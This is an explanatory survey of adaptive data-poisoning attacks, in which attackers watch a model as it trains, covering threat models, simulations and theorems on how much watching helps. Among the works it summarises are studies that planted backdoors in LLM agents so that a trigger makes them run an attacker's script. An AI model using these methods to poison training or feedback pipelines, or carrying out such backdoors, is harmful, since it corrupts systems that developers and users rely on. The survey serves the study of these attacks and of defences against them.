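# Adaptive data poisoning: attackers who watch a model being trained, and what they mean for oversight

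## What a poisoning attacker can see and change while a model trains

Data poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback that a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model does what an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Most research since then assumes that the attacker prepares all the corrupted data in advance. That assumption fits a model trained once on a fixed collection better than one that keeps learning from its users, because an attacker among them can see the result of one attempt before making the next.

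An attacker can use a script to post comments on web pages, hoping that a company will later collect those pages to train a language model, but never learns which comments end up in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. About 72% of the comments they inserted survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters that developers use to discard poor material. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt to comment on a random page a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

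An attacker with an ordinary chatbot account could give a thumbs-up to the answers they want more of. When the company releases a version trained on that feedback, they could question it, see what has changed and rate differently. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user can plant false claims in a model using only prompts and ratings. However, they tested one prepared batch of ratings rather than a user who reacts to successive versions.

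The comment poster is a static attacker, who chooses all the poisoned data before training starts. The user who changes tactics is an adaptive attacker, who chooses each poisoned item after observing how the model has responded so far.

### Training as a chain of updates

Both cases fit one simple description of training:

next model = F(current model, new data item)

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, and Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write the model's update in almost the same way, as θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ). Here F is the update rule, θ is the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), z is the data item and t is the step. In most neural networks F is a step of gradient descent, a small change to the weights that lowers the error on the latest data.

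A toy example shows why watching might help an attacker. Suppose the model is a single number, an estimate of an average, and F moves it a tenth of the way towards each new item. An item of 15 lifts an estimate of 5 to 6, but lifts an estimate of 14 only to 14.1. The effect of a poisoned item depends on the model's state when the item arrives, so an attacker who knows that state can choose the item to suit it.

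Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and release some of them to users while training continues. An attacker who can see only released checkpoints sees the model change only when a new one comes out, so a shorter cycle gives them more chances to correct a mistake. Cursor, a coding tool, has run training cycles of about five hours.

### What the attacker can see

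Some attackers cannot observe training at all. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can add documents to the text a model first learns from "and nothing more". This attacker does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data or any later training. In the largest model they trained, with 4 billion parameters, the poison still produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts designed to trigger it. An attacker can therefore do serious harm without watching training, but how much more harm watching makes possible is an open question.

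An attacker may also see the data, either as a complete set or as a stream. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every item so far but no future ones. They use "clairvoyant" for an attacker who acts step by step but knows the whole stream in advance, which is more than an attacker could be expected to know in most real systems.

Bose and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the attacker sees the weights after every update, and concede that this may seem unrealistic. They want a certificate, a proved upper limit on the harm any attacker within a stated budget can do, and for that purpose it is safer to overestimate the attacker's knowledge than to underestimate it. They add that an outsider can sometimes infer hidden parameters from a model's predictions. This argument is weaker for large models. Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact extraction is impossible,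 and that even building a copy that behaves the same is computationally prohibitive in general.

Most outsiders can see only the outputs of released checkpoints. Security researchers call this black-box access. They call it white-box access when the attacker knows the whole system, and grey-box access when the attacker knows something in between. These labels describe how much attackers know but not when they act, so a white-box attacker who submits all the poison on the first day is still static rather than adaptive.

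### What the attacker can change, and why

Attackers often control only part of a data item. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) describes such limits by assigning a number ρ(x, y) to changing item x into item y. These numbers may average at most 1 across the n items in a data set, with unchanged items counting as 0. If ρ is 1/η for every change, then altering k items gives an average of k/(ηn), so the attacker can alter at most a share η of the data. If ρ is 1/η for a change of label and infinite for every other change, the attacker can mark a spam message as legitimate but cannot rewrite the message.

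An attacker may also control the input but not the label. Someone who uploads a file to a malware-scanning service writes the whole file, but antivirus tools supply the label. A chatbot user controls the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. With an agent that learns from its own work, an outsider may control only the tasks it receives.

The attacker's budget limits all this, and researchers measure it in units that do not convert easily. Hu and colleagues measure it as a share of the training text, at most 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not.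 Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. An attacker posting comments would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place them at the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated.

Bose and colleagues instead give every incoming item the same fixed chance of being poisoned, so their attacker chooses the content of the poison but not when it arrives. An attacker who can poison a fixed number of items may be able to choose the timing as well, and one who can watch the model has a reason to save some poison for later.

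Zhang and colleagues write each of the attacker's goals as a quantity the attacker tries to keep low. For general damage, it is the negative of the distance between the current model and a good one, so lowering it pushes the two apart. For a target behaviour, it is the distance between the current model and one the attacker has chosen. For a backdoor, it is the model's error on a few special examples, measured against the answers the attacker wants.

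Poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in routine accuracy tests. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so tests without the trigger miss it. Hu and colleagues poisoned models to issue a command that downloads and runs a script when a trigger was present, such as a file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. The models almost never issued the command without a trigger. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so even a static attacker can change what the backdoor does after training has ended.

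### Four meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on poisoning use the word "adaptive" for at least four different abilities. In statistics, an adaptive adversary reads the sample before corrupting it. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with an "oblivious" adversary, who must choose the corruption before seeing the data. The learner receives the corrupted sample all at once, so the adversary has no sequence of models to react to. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) treats adaptivity as separate from the type of corruption allowed. This distinction is useful because an attacker who can only flip labels may or may not have read the data first.

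Zhang and colleagues, and Bose and colleagues, describe an attacker who sees the model change and responds to those changes. Only this kind of attacker is adaptive in the sense defined above.

Other attackers rehearse by testing and improving the poison on a copy of the victim or a stand-in for it. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) describes an attack on image classifiers that adjust themselves to the pictures they receive. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data, uses it to craft harmful pictures, and has no contact with the real target until the pictures are ready. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a whole stand-in agent, so the attacker can try a draft, see where it failed and revise it. This attacker adapts to the stand-in but not to the victim.

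In the remaining sense, used by Vassilev and colleagues, an attack is adaptive when it takes account of the defences in place. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poisoned data to get past filters that discard unusual training items. One of their ideas was to place poisoned items close together so that none looked isolated. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% without watching any training.

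| Meaning of "adaptive" | What the attacker learns before choosing the poison | Must the attacker observe the victim during training? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the sample first | The contents of the clean data set | No | Blanc and Valiant |
| Sees the model as it trains (adaptive attacker) | The weights or answers after earlier updates | Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rehearses on a copy | How a stand-in reacts to draft poison | No | Lin and colleagues |
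| Knows the defence (defence-aware attacker) | Which filter or training method the developer uses | No | Koh and colleagues |

Results about one of these abilities do not automatically apply to another. A theorem about an attacker who reads a data set once does not establish what the same attacker could do over fifty updates. A high success rate after rehearsal shows that hiding the training run would not have stopped the attack, but it cannot show that watching the victim helps, because nobody watched it. A paper's section on "adaptive attacks" may not report a test. *SAGE* (2026) presents a filter that compares training items with verified examples. It discusses attackers who make their poison look less like known poison, but leaves the evaluation to future work.

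One person can have several of these abilities, and more knowledge does not always produce a stronger attack. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) let an attacker prepare the poison on a copy of the model trained with exactly the victim's defence. They judged this the best way to attack the defence, but the attack was less effective because the defence made the poison too hard to optimise. Graf and colleagues assume that the comment poster can also do some testing, by running publicly released filtering tools on a comment before posting it.

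### Where training can be watched

In continual learning, a model keeps updating as new data arrive. Spam filters and malware detectors often work this way, since spam and malware keep changing. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes a "semi-online" case, where only the model at the end of the data stream matters to the attacker, from a "fully-online" case, where the model is in use throughout and every intermediate version matters. The fully-online case is closer to a deployed product.

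Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In the classic version, people compare or rate answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference methods leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and minimises

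loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)])

where r is the logarithm of how much likelier the answer is under the current model than under a frozen reference copy, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. A related method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers.

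The feedback pipeline is the path from users' ratings to changes in the model. When a provider retrains repeatedly on these ratings, the pipeline forms a closed loop, in which the model's outputs influence the data it trains on next. The loop also limits the attacker, who can reward only what the model writes. Hillel and colleagues worked around this limit by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewarding the false one.

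Federated learning spreads training over many participants, such as phones or hospitals, who keep their data to themselves. In each round, a server sends out the shared model, participants train it on their own data and return their changes, and the server combines them. A dishonest participant therefore receives the current weights, which few other outsiders do. They can poison their local data or tamper with the returned changes directly, which researchers call model poisoning. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes a participant who controls their own training but not the other participants or how the server combines changes. This attacker has the unusual goal of making the shared model leak other people's private records, and queries it after a round to extract them.

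A self-evolving agent is an AI agent that rewrites its own memory, skills or weights from experience in use. Lin and colleagues study a version in which a "solver" attempts tasks and an "evolver" reads the record of those attempts and writes the lessons into skills, which are reusable instructions that the solver loads for later tasks. The weights stay fixed, but the update has the familiar form: next skills = F(current skills, latest experience). The attacker can submit a limited number of tasks, each with an instruction and a reference answer, but cannot see the victim's skills or its work. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes attacks on skills from two older kinds. In one, the attacker plants false records in an agent's memory for it to retrieve later. In the other, the attacker exploits the agent's reflection on past work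 by feeding it experiences that are correct in one context, so that it draws a rule that is far too general.

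## Mathematical models and simulations: poisoning as steering

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, whose next state depends on its current state and a chosen input. A model's update rule has the same form, and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, used this to treat many kinds of attack as control problems. In poisoning, the model is the state and the poisoned item is the input. The attacker tries to minimize a combination of the effort of changing the data and the distance between the resulting model and the one they want.

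Zhu treats a static attacker's problem as having one step, with the entire poisoned data set as a single input. When the model updates after each item and the attacker can respond, there are as many steps as items. Each item moves the model immediately and changes what later items can achieve, so the attacker has to consider both effects. An item that takes a lot of effort may be worthwhile if the model stays where the item pushed it, while an easy one may be wasted if clean data soon undo the damage.

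### A small worked example

This example is this text's own calculation. It returns to the learner that estimates an average, whose true value is now 0. The estimate x moves a fraction h of the way towards each new item z:

x′ = (1 − h)x + hz

Let h be 0.1, and let the clean items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. As in the model that Bose and colleagues use, each item has a fixed probability e of coming from the attacker, who here may supply only +1 or −1. The attacker wants the average squared error, E[x²], to be as large as possible. (E means the long-run average.)

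Squaring the update and averaging gives

E[x′²] = (1 − h)²E[x²] + 2h(1 − h)E[xz] + h²E[z²]

In the long run the two sides settle down, so E[x′²] = E[x²]. Clean items have mean 0 and do not depend on x, so they add nothing to E[xz]. Poisoned items, written a, add e·E[xa]. E[z²] is 1 with or without the attack, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. Rearranging gives

E[x²] = h/(2 − h) + 2(1 − h)e·E[xa]/(2 − h)

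The first term is the error without any attack, which arises because random items move the estimate to either side of zero. The second is the attacker's contribution, which depends on how well the pushes match the current sign of x.

A static attacker who has not seen the data does best by pushing the same way every time, because opposite pushes cancel out. This moves the average of x to e, so E[xa] = e and the attack adds 2(1 − h)e²/(2 − h). An adaptive attacker can see x and always push it further from zero. Then E[xa] is E|x|, the average distance of x from zero, and the attack adds 2(1 − h)e·E|x|/(2 − h).

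| Chance that an item is poisoned (e) | Error without an attack | Added by the fixed push | Added by the adaptive attacker | Adaptive ÷ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.053 | 0.00009 | 0.0018 | 18 to 19 |
| 20% | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.052 | 1.4 |

The ratio in the last column is E|x|/e, so watching helps most when the random drift is large relative to the attacker's budget. An attacker with 1% of the items cannot move the estimate far alone but can add to random swings already under way, while an attacker with 20% can move it far without them. A large ratio can still mean little harm, since the adaptive attacker with 1% adds only about 3% to the existing error. Watching also helps less when the learner drifts less, so lowering h from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the ratio at 1% to about 6.

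The fixed push shifts the average of the incoming data, so an overseer with a long enough record would be able to detect it. The adaptive attacker pushes up about as often as down, which leaves the mean and variance of the data unchanged. To find this attack, an overseer would have to compare each item with the state of the model when the item arrived.

An attacker could calculate x at every step without watching, and plan all the same pushes before training began, if they knew the starting estimate, every clean item and the moments when they could act. Experiments that give the attacker this knowledge in advance therefore do not test the effect of watching, even when the poison is well timed.

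### Planning several steps ahead

In the worked example, the best push for the current step is also the best for later steps. This stops being true when changing the data is penalized, as it is in the model of Zhang and colleagues. They describe the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The state is the victim's model and the clean item that just arrived. The action is the item the attacker passes on in its place. The victim's model then updates, and the environment draws the next clean item at random. Bose and colleagues build their certificate on a similar process.

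At each step the attacker pays a running cost:

g = λ × (distance from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change to the item)

Here λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the effort. Later costs count for less, by a factor γ per step. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, a cost 100 steps away counts 37% as much as one paid now. If V(s) is the lowest total cost the attacker can expect from state s onwards, then

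V(s) = the minimum over actions a of [g(s, a) + γ × E V(next state)]

The last term puts a number on the position in which an action leaves the attacker.

The attacker knows the update rule and the initial model, but not the distribution that the data come from. Zhang and colleagues give this attacker two methods, one of which is to replan at every step. The attacker estimates the distribution from the items already seen, samples a series of future items from it, and works out the best sequence of changes for those items. They make only the first change, then wait for the next real item and plan again, so a wrong forecast does limited damage to the attack.

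The other method is to use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that takes the state and outputs a poisoned item. The attacker trains it once, before the attack, on data collected earlier. The network learns on a simulated victim and then responds to the real one, so this method combines rehearsal with watching. The attacker does not need a formula for the update rule, provided that they can try out updates.

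An attacker who doesn't know the data distribution can plan with an estimate of it. Let ε be the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, and let C be the largest possible cost of a single step. Zhang and colleagues prove that using the estimate instead of the true distribution raises the attacker's cost by at most γCε/(1 − γ)². When the data come from a finite set of items, ε shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items observed.

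However, the bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99 it equals 9,900 × Cε, while the total cost can never exceed 100 × C, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.01. For a data set of only 100 distinct items, their formula requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee an ε that small with 95% confidence. The attackers in their experiments did well with far fewer, so the evidence that the attacker's ignorance hardly matters comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

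In the simplest experiment, the victim sorts a stream of numbers into two clusters. The numbers come from bell curves centred on −1 and +1. The victim's cluster centres start at −2 and +2 and would normally move inwards, but the attacker wants them at −3 and +3. After 500 steps the total costs were:

| Attacker | Knows future data? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 3,643 |
| Greedy, minimises the immediate cost | No | 3,372 |
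| Learned policy | No | 1,267 |
| Replans at every step | No | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant, plans with the whole stream | Yes | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker saved about 7% and the replanning attacker about 65%. The victim moves its centres by at most about a hundredth of the distance to a new item, so a large change to an item brings only a tiny immediate gain, and the greedy attacker avoids it. The planners made large changes early, despite the heavy penalty, and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place.

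The pattern was similar on ten tasks with real data, five using a simple classifier and five using clustering. The replanning attacker matched the clairvoyant one on the seven tasks where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limited computing time meant it could plan only 20 steps ahead, and the learned policy did better. On all ten tasks, the greedy attacker was barely more effective than no attack.

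These results measure the value of planning rather than of watching the model, because the greedy attacker could see it too. Zhang and colleagues did not test a static attacker without knowledge of the future. They did show that an attacker who can follow the model loses very little by not knowing what data will come next, at least when the data source does not change.

### When to use a limited budget

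Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change every item but penalize the changes. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri allow changes to a fixed number of items in a stream of 400, so the attacker must also decide which ones to change. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and chooses all the poison before training. By the definitions used here, this attacker is static, though it has more information than most adaptive attackers would have.

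The attack finds the best positions by calculating how a small change to each item would alter the model many steps later, which means multiplying together the effects of all the updates in between. In the worked example, each update keeps 90% of the existing estimate, so after 22 updates only a tenth of an item's original effect remains. An attacker who cares only about the final model (the semi-online case) should therefore act late, and one who wants the model to be wrong throughout (the fully-online case) should start early.

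The experiments mostly followed this logic. In the semi-online case, the attacks changed items near the end of the stream if the learning rate (the size of each update) stayed constant or fell slowly. In the fully-online case, they mostly changed items near the beginning, although on some image data one attack spread its changes more widely. When the learning rate fell quickly, the early items mattered most in both cases, and the attacks were more effective. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of many recent models, so that no version depends heavily on a few items, but did not test this.

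Their attacks generally did more damage than flipping labels or inserting, at random positions, poison designed for non-streaming training. The order of the data is therefore valuable to an attacker, but the comparison doesn't measure what a person would gain by observing the model without already knowing the stream. The learner's only defence was a cap on the size of each item's features. The two researchers tested filters in later work.

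### How hard an attacker has to push

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who changes labels rather than inputs. Suppose that y is an item's true label and y* the label the attacker wants. The learner receives

(1 − a)y + ay*

where a is the strength of the change, from 0 for none to 1 for full replacement. The attacker sees the current model and the current batch of data but not future batches.

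When a simple linear learner trains on very large batches, random differences between batches cancel out, and a constant a eventually moves the learner a fraction a of the way to the attacker's target. The attacker then balances a cost proportional to C × a² for changing the labels against one proportional to (1 − a)² for the distance that remains. The total is lowest at

a = 1/(C + 1)

If changes are heavily penalized, with C at 3, the learner moves a quarter of the way. At C = 1 it moves halfway. If the attacker wants every answer reversed, the average label the learner receives changes sign at this halfway point, so accuracy in the model drops from 100% to 0% as C falls below 1.

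C reflects the attacker's priorities, so this threshold does not measure how robust the learner is. The result also assumes that the attacker can alter every label. If the attacker can alter only a share ρ of each large batch, the same change moves the learner ρ × a of the way. An attacker who controls 1% of the labels and cannot push them beyond the target value therefore moves the learner at most 1% of the way.

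With small batches, the attacker can move the learner further using weaker changes. At C = 1 and a batch size of one, the learner moves on average 75% of the way to the target rather than 50%, while the average strength of the changes falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The attacker sees each input and makes the largest changes where the true and target answers differ most. In a large batch, the attacker must use one value of a for many different inputs. Margiotta and colleagues found that the advantage returns at any batch size if the attacker can choose a separately for each item. Their formula depends only on the learner's average weights, so this gain comes from seeing the data rather than from reacting to random changes in the model.

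Margiotta and colleagues also compared several strategies in simulation. An attacker who applied the same a throughout had the highest costs, a clairvoyant attacker had the lowest, and a "greedy" attacker came close to the clairvoyant one. This greedy attacker uses a different rule from the one that failed in the clustering experiment. It multiplies the benefit at the next step by a factor that reflects how long the learner retains a change, about 50 in the linear simulations. This gives the attacker much of the advantage of a long plan without having to compute one.

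Accuracy also dropped with real images, when networks learned to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, or cats from dogs. In the two largest networks, only the final layer was learning during the attack.

### Attackers who must first infer the learner

In reinforcement learning, the training data do not exist in advance because they depend on what the learner does. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) presents an attack for this setting. The attacker intercepts the record of the learner's actions and rewards before each update, but can alter it in only a limited number of rounds. The attacker does not know how the environment works and cannot experiment in it.

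In each round, the attacker predicts how the learner would change after training on the clean record and after training on a poisoned one. The attacker strikes if the difference is large compared with earlier rounds. With 10 strikes left and 100 rounds to go, for example, the difference must be in the top 10% of those seen so far. The attacker also trains a separate network on the true rewards to estimate how well the learner is really doing, and uses that estimate to design the poison.

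If the attacker can see the learner's weights, they copy them to make these predictions. Otherwise, they train an imitation of the learner with the same algorithm on the same records that the learner receives. The attack was weaker with an imitation than with the real weights, but it still reduced the learner's rewards. The attacker must still know which algorithm the learner uses, and an outsider might not know this.

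Sun and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. In almost all cases, poisoning at moments chosen by prediction did more damage than using the same method at random moments. This is more direct evidence than the clustering experiment that following a learner helps an attacker, but it covers only timing, because both versions followed the learner when designing the poison. Random changes to the rewards were much less effective and sometimes helped the learner.

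*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes a more recent attack that needs less inside knowledge. It targets systems that repeatedly choose among options, such as which item to recommend, and learn from the results. The attacker alters the descriptions of the options and sees what the system chooses, but not its weights or rewards. The attacker builds a substitute model from recent choices and rebuilds it at intervals as the system changes. In simulations on three data sets, including restaurant and film ratings, the attack caused 2.8 times as much lost reward as earlier attacks did.

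The substitute assumes that the victim deliberately tries options it is unsure about, a common but not universal design. It is also guaranteed to stay accurate only if there is a limit to how fast the victim changes. If the victim changed a great deal between rebuilds, the attacker would be working from an outdated substitute.

### Size, delay and a trainer who responds

Planning took a lot of computation even for these small learners. Zhang and colleagues reduced their data to at most 30 features and allowed up to 24 hours of computing for an attack of 300 steps. Margiotta and colleagues could not compute the clairvoyant attack for a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units, and they let their reinforcement-learning attacker see only that network's final layer. A large language model has billions of weights, and none of these simulations shows that anyone could plan an attack on one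 in the same way. They do not rule out such attacks either, because the weighted greedy rule performed well with little planning.

Most of the simulated attackers also get fresh information after every update, whereas a chatbot user may see a new checkpoint only after thousands of updates. In the worked example, with h at 0.1 and 1% of the items poisoned, an attacker whose view of x is 22 updates old adds only about twice as much error as the fixed push, compared with 18 to 19 times as much when there is no delay. This is because the random swing the attacker saw has mostly faded by the time they act on it. Delay would matter less to an attacker tracking slow, lasting changes in the model, such as whether it had begun to repeat a false claim.

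In nearly all of this work the trainer does not respond to the attack, a limitation that Zhu noted in 2018. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) models the attacker and the trainer as opponents. The model learns a series of tasks, the attacker knows the model's current state and the current data, and the trainer decides how far each new task may move the model. Hu and Duan prove that if the attacker can poison a fixed share of the tasks and shift their data in a chosen direction, a trainer who only limits these movements cannot guarantee that the model settles on the right answer. Limits strict enough to block the poison would also block genuine changes in the data, and the trainer cannot tell the two apart.

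## Theorems on how much watching helps

A simulation tests one attacker against one learner, whereas a theorem can cover every attacker within a budget. The main theorems about watching are compatible, despite seeming to contradict each other, because their attackers see different things. Blanc and Valiant prove that an attacker who reads the whole data set before corrupting it gains little over one who does not, provided the learner collects enough extra data. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) shows that an attacker who watches a learner collect a random sample can make the sample useless. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) finds that watching what a learner has learned can turn an impractically slow attack into a fast one.

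### Seeing the data

Blanc and Valiant compare two attackers, both limited to changes whose costs ρ(x, y) average at most 1 per item. The adaptive attacker reads a sample of n independent items from a distribution D and then decides what to change. The oblivious attacker in effect replaces D with another distribution D′, and the learner draws its n items from D′.

An example from *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* shows how seeing the sample can help an attacker. An algorithm counts the heads in a series of fair coin flips and accepts if the count is divisible by 100. With 10,000 flips, the count typically varies by about 50 from the average, so the algorithm accepts about 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker can make the coin slightly unfair, but this hardly changes how often the algorithm accepts. An attacker who sees the flips can make it accept every time by changing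 at most 50 of them, or 0.5%.

The remedy is to collect more data than the algorithm needs and use a random sample of it. Suppose the learner collects a million flips, the attacker alters 0.5% of them, and the learner then picks 10,000 at random to count. The attacker knows all million flips but not which ones the learner will pick. The count again varies by about 50, and the algorithm again accepts about 1% of the time.

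Blanc and Valiant prove that this works for every algorithm and every cost function. Take any yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output, such as whether a trained spam filter lets a certain message through. Compare the best chance of a "yes" that an oblivious attacker can achieve against the original algorithm with the best chance that a sample-reading attacker can achieve against the version that uses a random n out of m items. The two differ by at most ε if

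m = O(n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴)

where O(...) means "at most a constant times". The number d, which they call the degree, is the largest number of forms the attacker can give to a single item, including its original form. If the attacker can only delete items, or only flip a label with two values, d is 2. If the attacker can rewrite items freely, d is the number of possible items, and ln d is proportional to the length of an item in bits.

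To prove this, it is enough to imitate the attacker who reads the sample with a mixture of oblivious attackers, meaning one chosen at random from a group. A mixture succeeds at the average rate of its members, so at least one member must do as well as the mixture. A single oblivious attacker can't always imitate one who reads the sample, as an example from Blanc and Valiant shows. Suppose the data are fair coin flips and the attacker may change half of them. An attacker who reads the sample can turn over whichever face is rarer, leaving all heads or all tails. A random pair from this sample is two heads or two tails, with equal chances, and no coin produces that pattern in independent flips. A mixture of two oblivious attackers does produce it if one always supplies heads, the other always supplies tails, and each is equally likely to be chosen.

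The proof builds the mixture by dividing the attacker's possible corrupted samples into cases according to the values of k randomly chosen items. The pinning lemma implies that, within most cases, the other items, taken in small groups, are nearly independent, as they would be if an oblivious attacker had supplied them. This requires k to be about n² ln d/ε². But each case must also stay within the limits on an oblivious attacker, and using more items to define the cases makes this harder to guarantee. Guaranteeing it requires m to be about n²k ln d/ε², and substituting the value of k gives the bound.

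The bound is far too large to use in practice. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 items, with d = 2 and ε = 0.1, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵ items, before multiplying by the unstated constant. The theorem rules out an advantage that grows exponentially with the size of the sample, but it does not show that using a random half or tenth of a data set stops an attacker from gaining anything by reading the data.

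Some extra data is necessary against an attacker who sees the sample. Suppose a source produces N different items with equal probability, and a learner wants to estimate N. The learner can use repeats, which start to appear after about √N draws. An attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats, but an oblivious attacker can't, because it doesn't know which items will repeat. Blanc and Valiant prove that the number of samples needed rises from about √N to about N, ignoring logarithmic factors. If N is a million, it rises from about 1,000 to about a million. So if n samples are enough against an oblivious attacker, the hardest tasks need between n² and n⁴ against one who sees the sample. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues had already found a smaller gap in a more standard problem, testing whether the mean of a bell curve in many dimensions is zero. In that problem, if 1,000 samples are enough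 against an oblivious attacker who adds items, about 10,000 are needed against one who reads the sample.

For some algorithms the extra data is unnecessary. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* proved that algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages behave almost the same against both attackers. It also proved the equivalence for attackers who only add items, and conjectured the general result that Blanc and Valiant later proved.

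The equivalence also holds for an attacker who adds items to a stream as it arrives, knowing the earlier items but not the later ones. This attacker is at least as strong as an oblivious one and no stronger than one who reads everything, so the random selection works here too. But the learner must wait until the stream ends to make its selection, so a model that updates after each item cannot use this method.

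Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, show what can go wrong when there are infinitely many possible items. Each distribution in the family they use mostly produces one uninformative item, sometimes an item from a hidden set, and occasionally a marker that identifies the set. A learner can normally wait for a marker, but an attacker who reads the sample can delete the markers. Without them, the learner cannot tell the whole set from a small part of it when the set is so large that no item from it appears twice.

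An attacker who can only add items can cause the same confusion. Given a sample from either of the two distributions, this attacker adds the items that the deleting attacker would have removed from a sample of the other, so that the two samples look alike. Earlier work had proved that an oblivious attacker who adds items cannot do this. Against that attacker, the learner can still get its error within a fixed multiple of the attacker's share of the data, but no amount of data is enough to do so against an attacker who reads the sample.

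This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant, because their m grows with ln d, and d is infinite here. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived", and data on a computer can take only finitely many values. The latest version of Blanc and Valiant's paper cites the result as a limit on how far their own extends.

### Seeing the learner's random choices

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev study a game in which the attacker writes the entire stream. After each item, the learner decides at random whether to keep it, and the attacker sees the decision before choosing the next item. The learner wants its sample to represent the stream, meaning that for every set in some chosen family, the fraction of the sample in that set is within ε of the fraction of the stream in it. If the items are numbers, the family might be all sets of the form "at most x", which is enough to estimate the median.

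The attack works by repeatedly halving a range. Suppose the range is 0 to 16.

| The attacker sends | The learner's random decision | The attacker's next range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Keep | 8 to 16 |
| 12 | Drop | 8 to 12 |
| 10 | Keep | 10 to 12 |
| 11 | Drop | 10 to 11 |

The learner has kept 8 and 10 and dropped 11 and 12, so every kept number is below every dropped one. The whole sample is at most 10, compared with only half of the stream. The attack works whatever the learner's random choices are, because the attacker always sends a number above everything kept so far and below everything dropped. A learner that keeps each item with a 1% chance ends up with about 1% of the stream, and these are exactly its smallest numbers. A static attacker cannot do this, because each number depends on the learner's previous decision.

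The attack is almost as effective against reservoir sampling, in which the learner always holds k items and later arrivals replace earlier ones at random. Under the attack, the final sample comes from roughly the smallest k ln n of the stream's n items.

With whole numbers, the example stops after four steps because there is nothing left between 10 and 11. A stream of 1,000 items would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe the simple attack as "theoretical only". They also prove that a large enough sample is safe from every attacker. Let |R| be the number of sets in the family and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Reservoir sampling succeeds if it keeps at least

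k = 2(ln |R| + ln(2/δ))/ε²

items. For 32-bit numbers and sets of the form "at most x", |R| is 2³². With ε at 0.05 and δ at 1%, about 22,000 items are enough, however long the stream is. If the learner cared about only one set, chosen in advance, about 4,200 would be enough.

These figures differ because the attacker's advantage comes from choosing among many sets. The learner makes each random decision after the item arrives, so the attacker cannot reliably push the sample's error on any one set in a chosen direction. But the attacker can see which sets the sample is starting to misrepresent and send items that make those errors worse.

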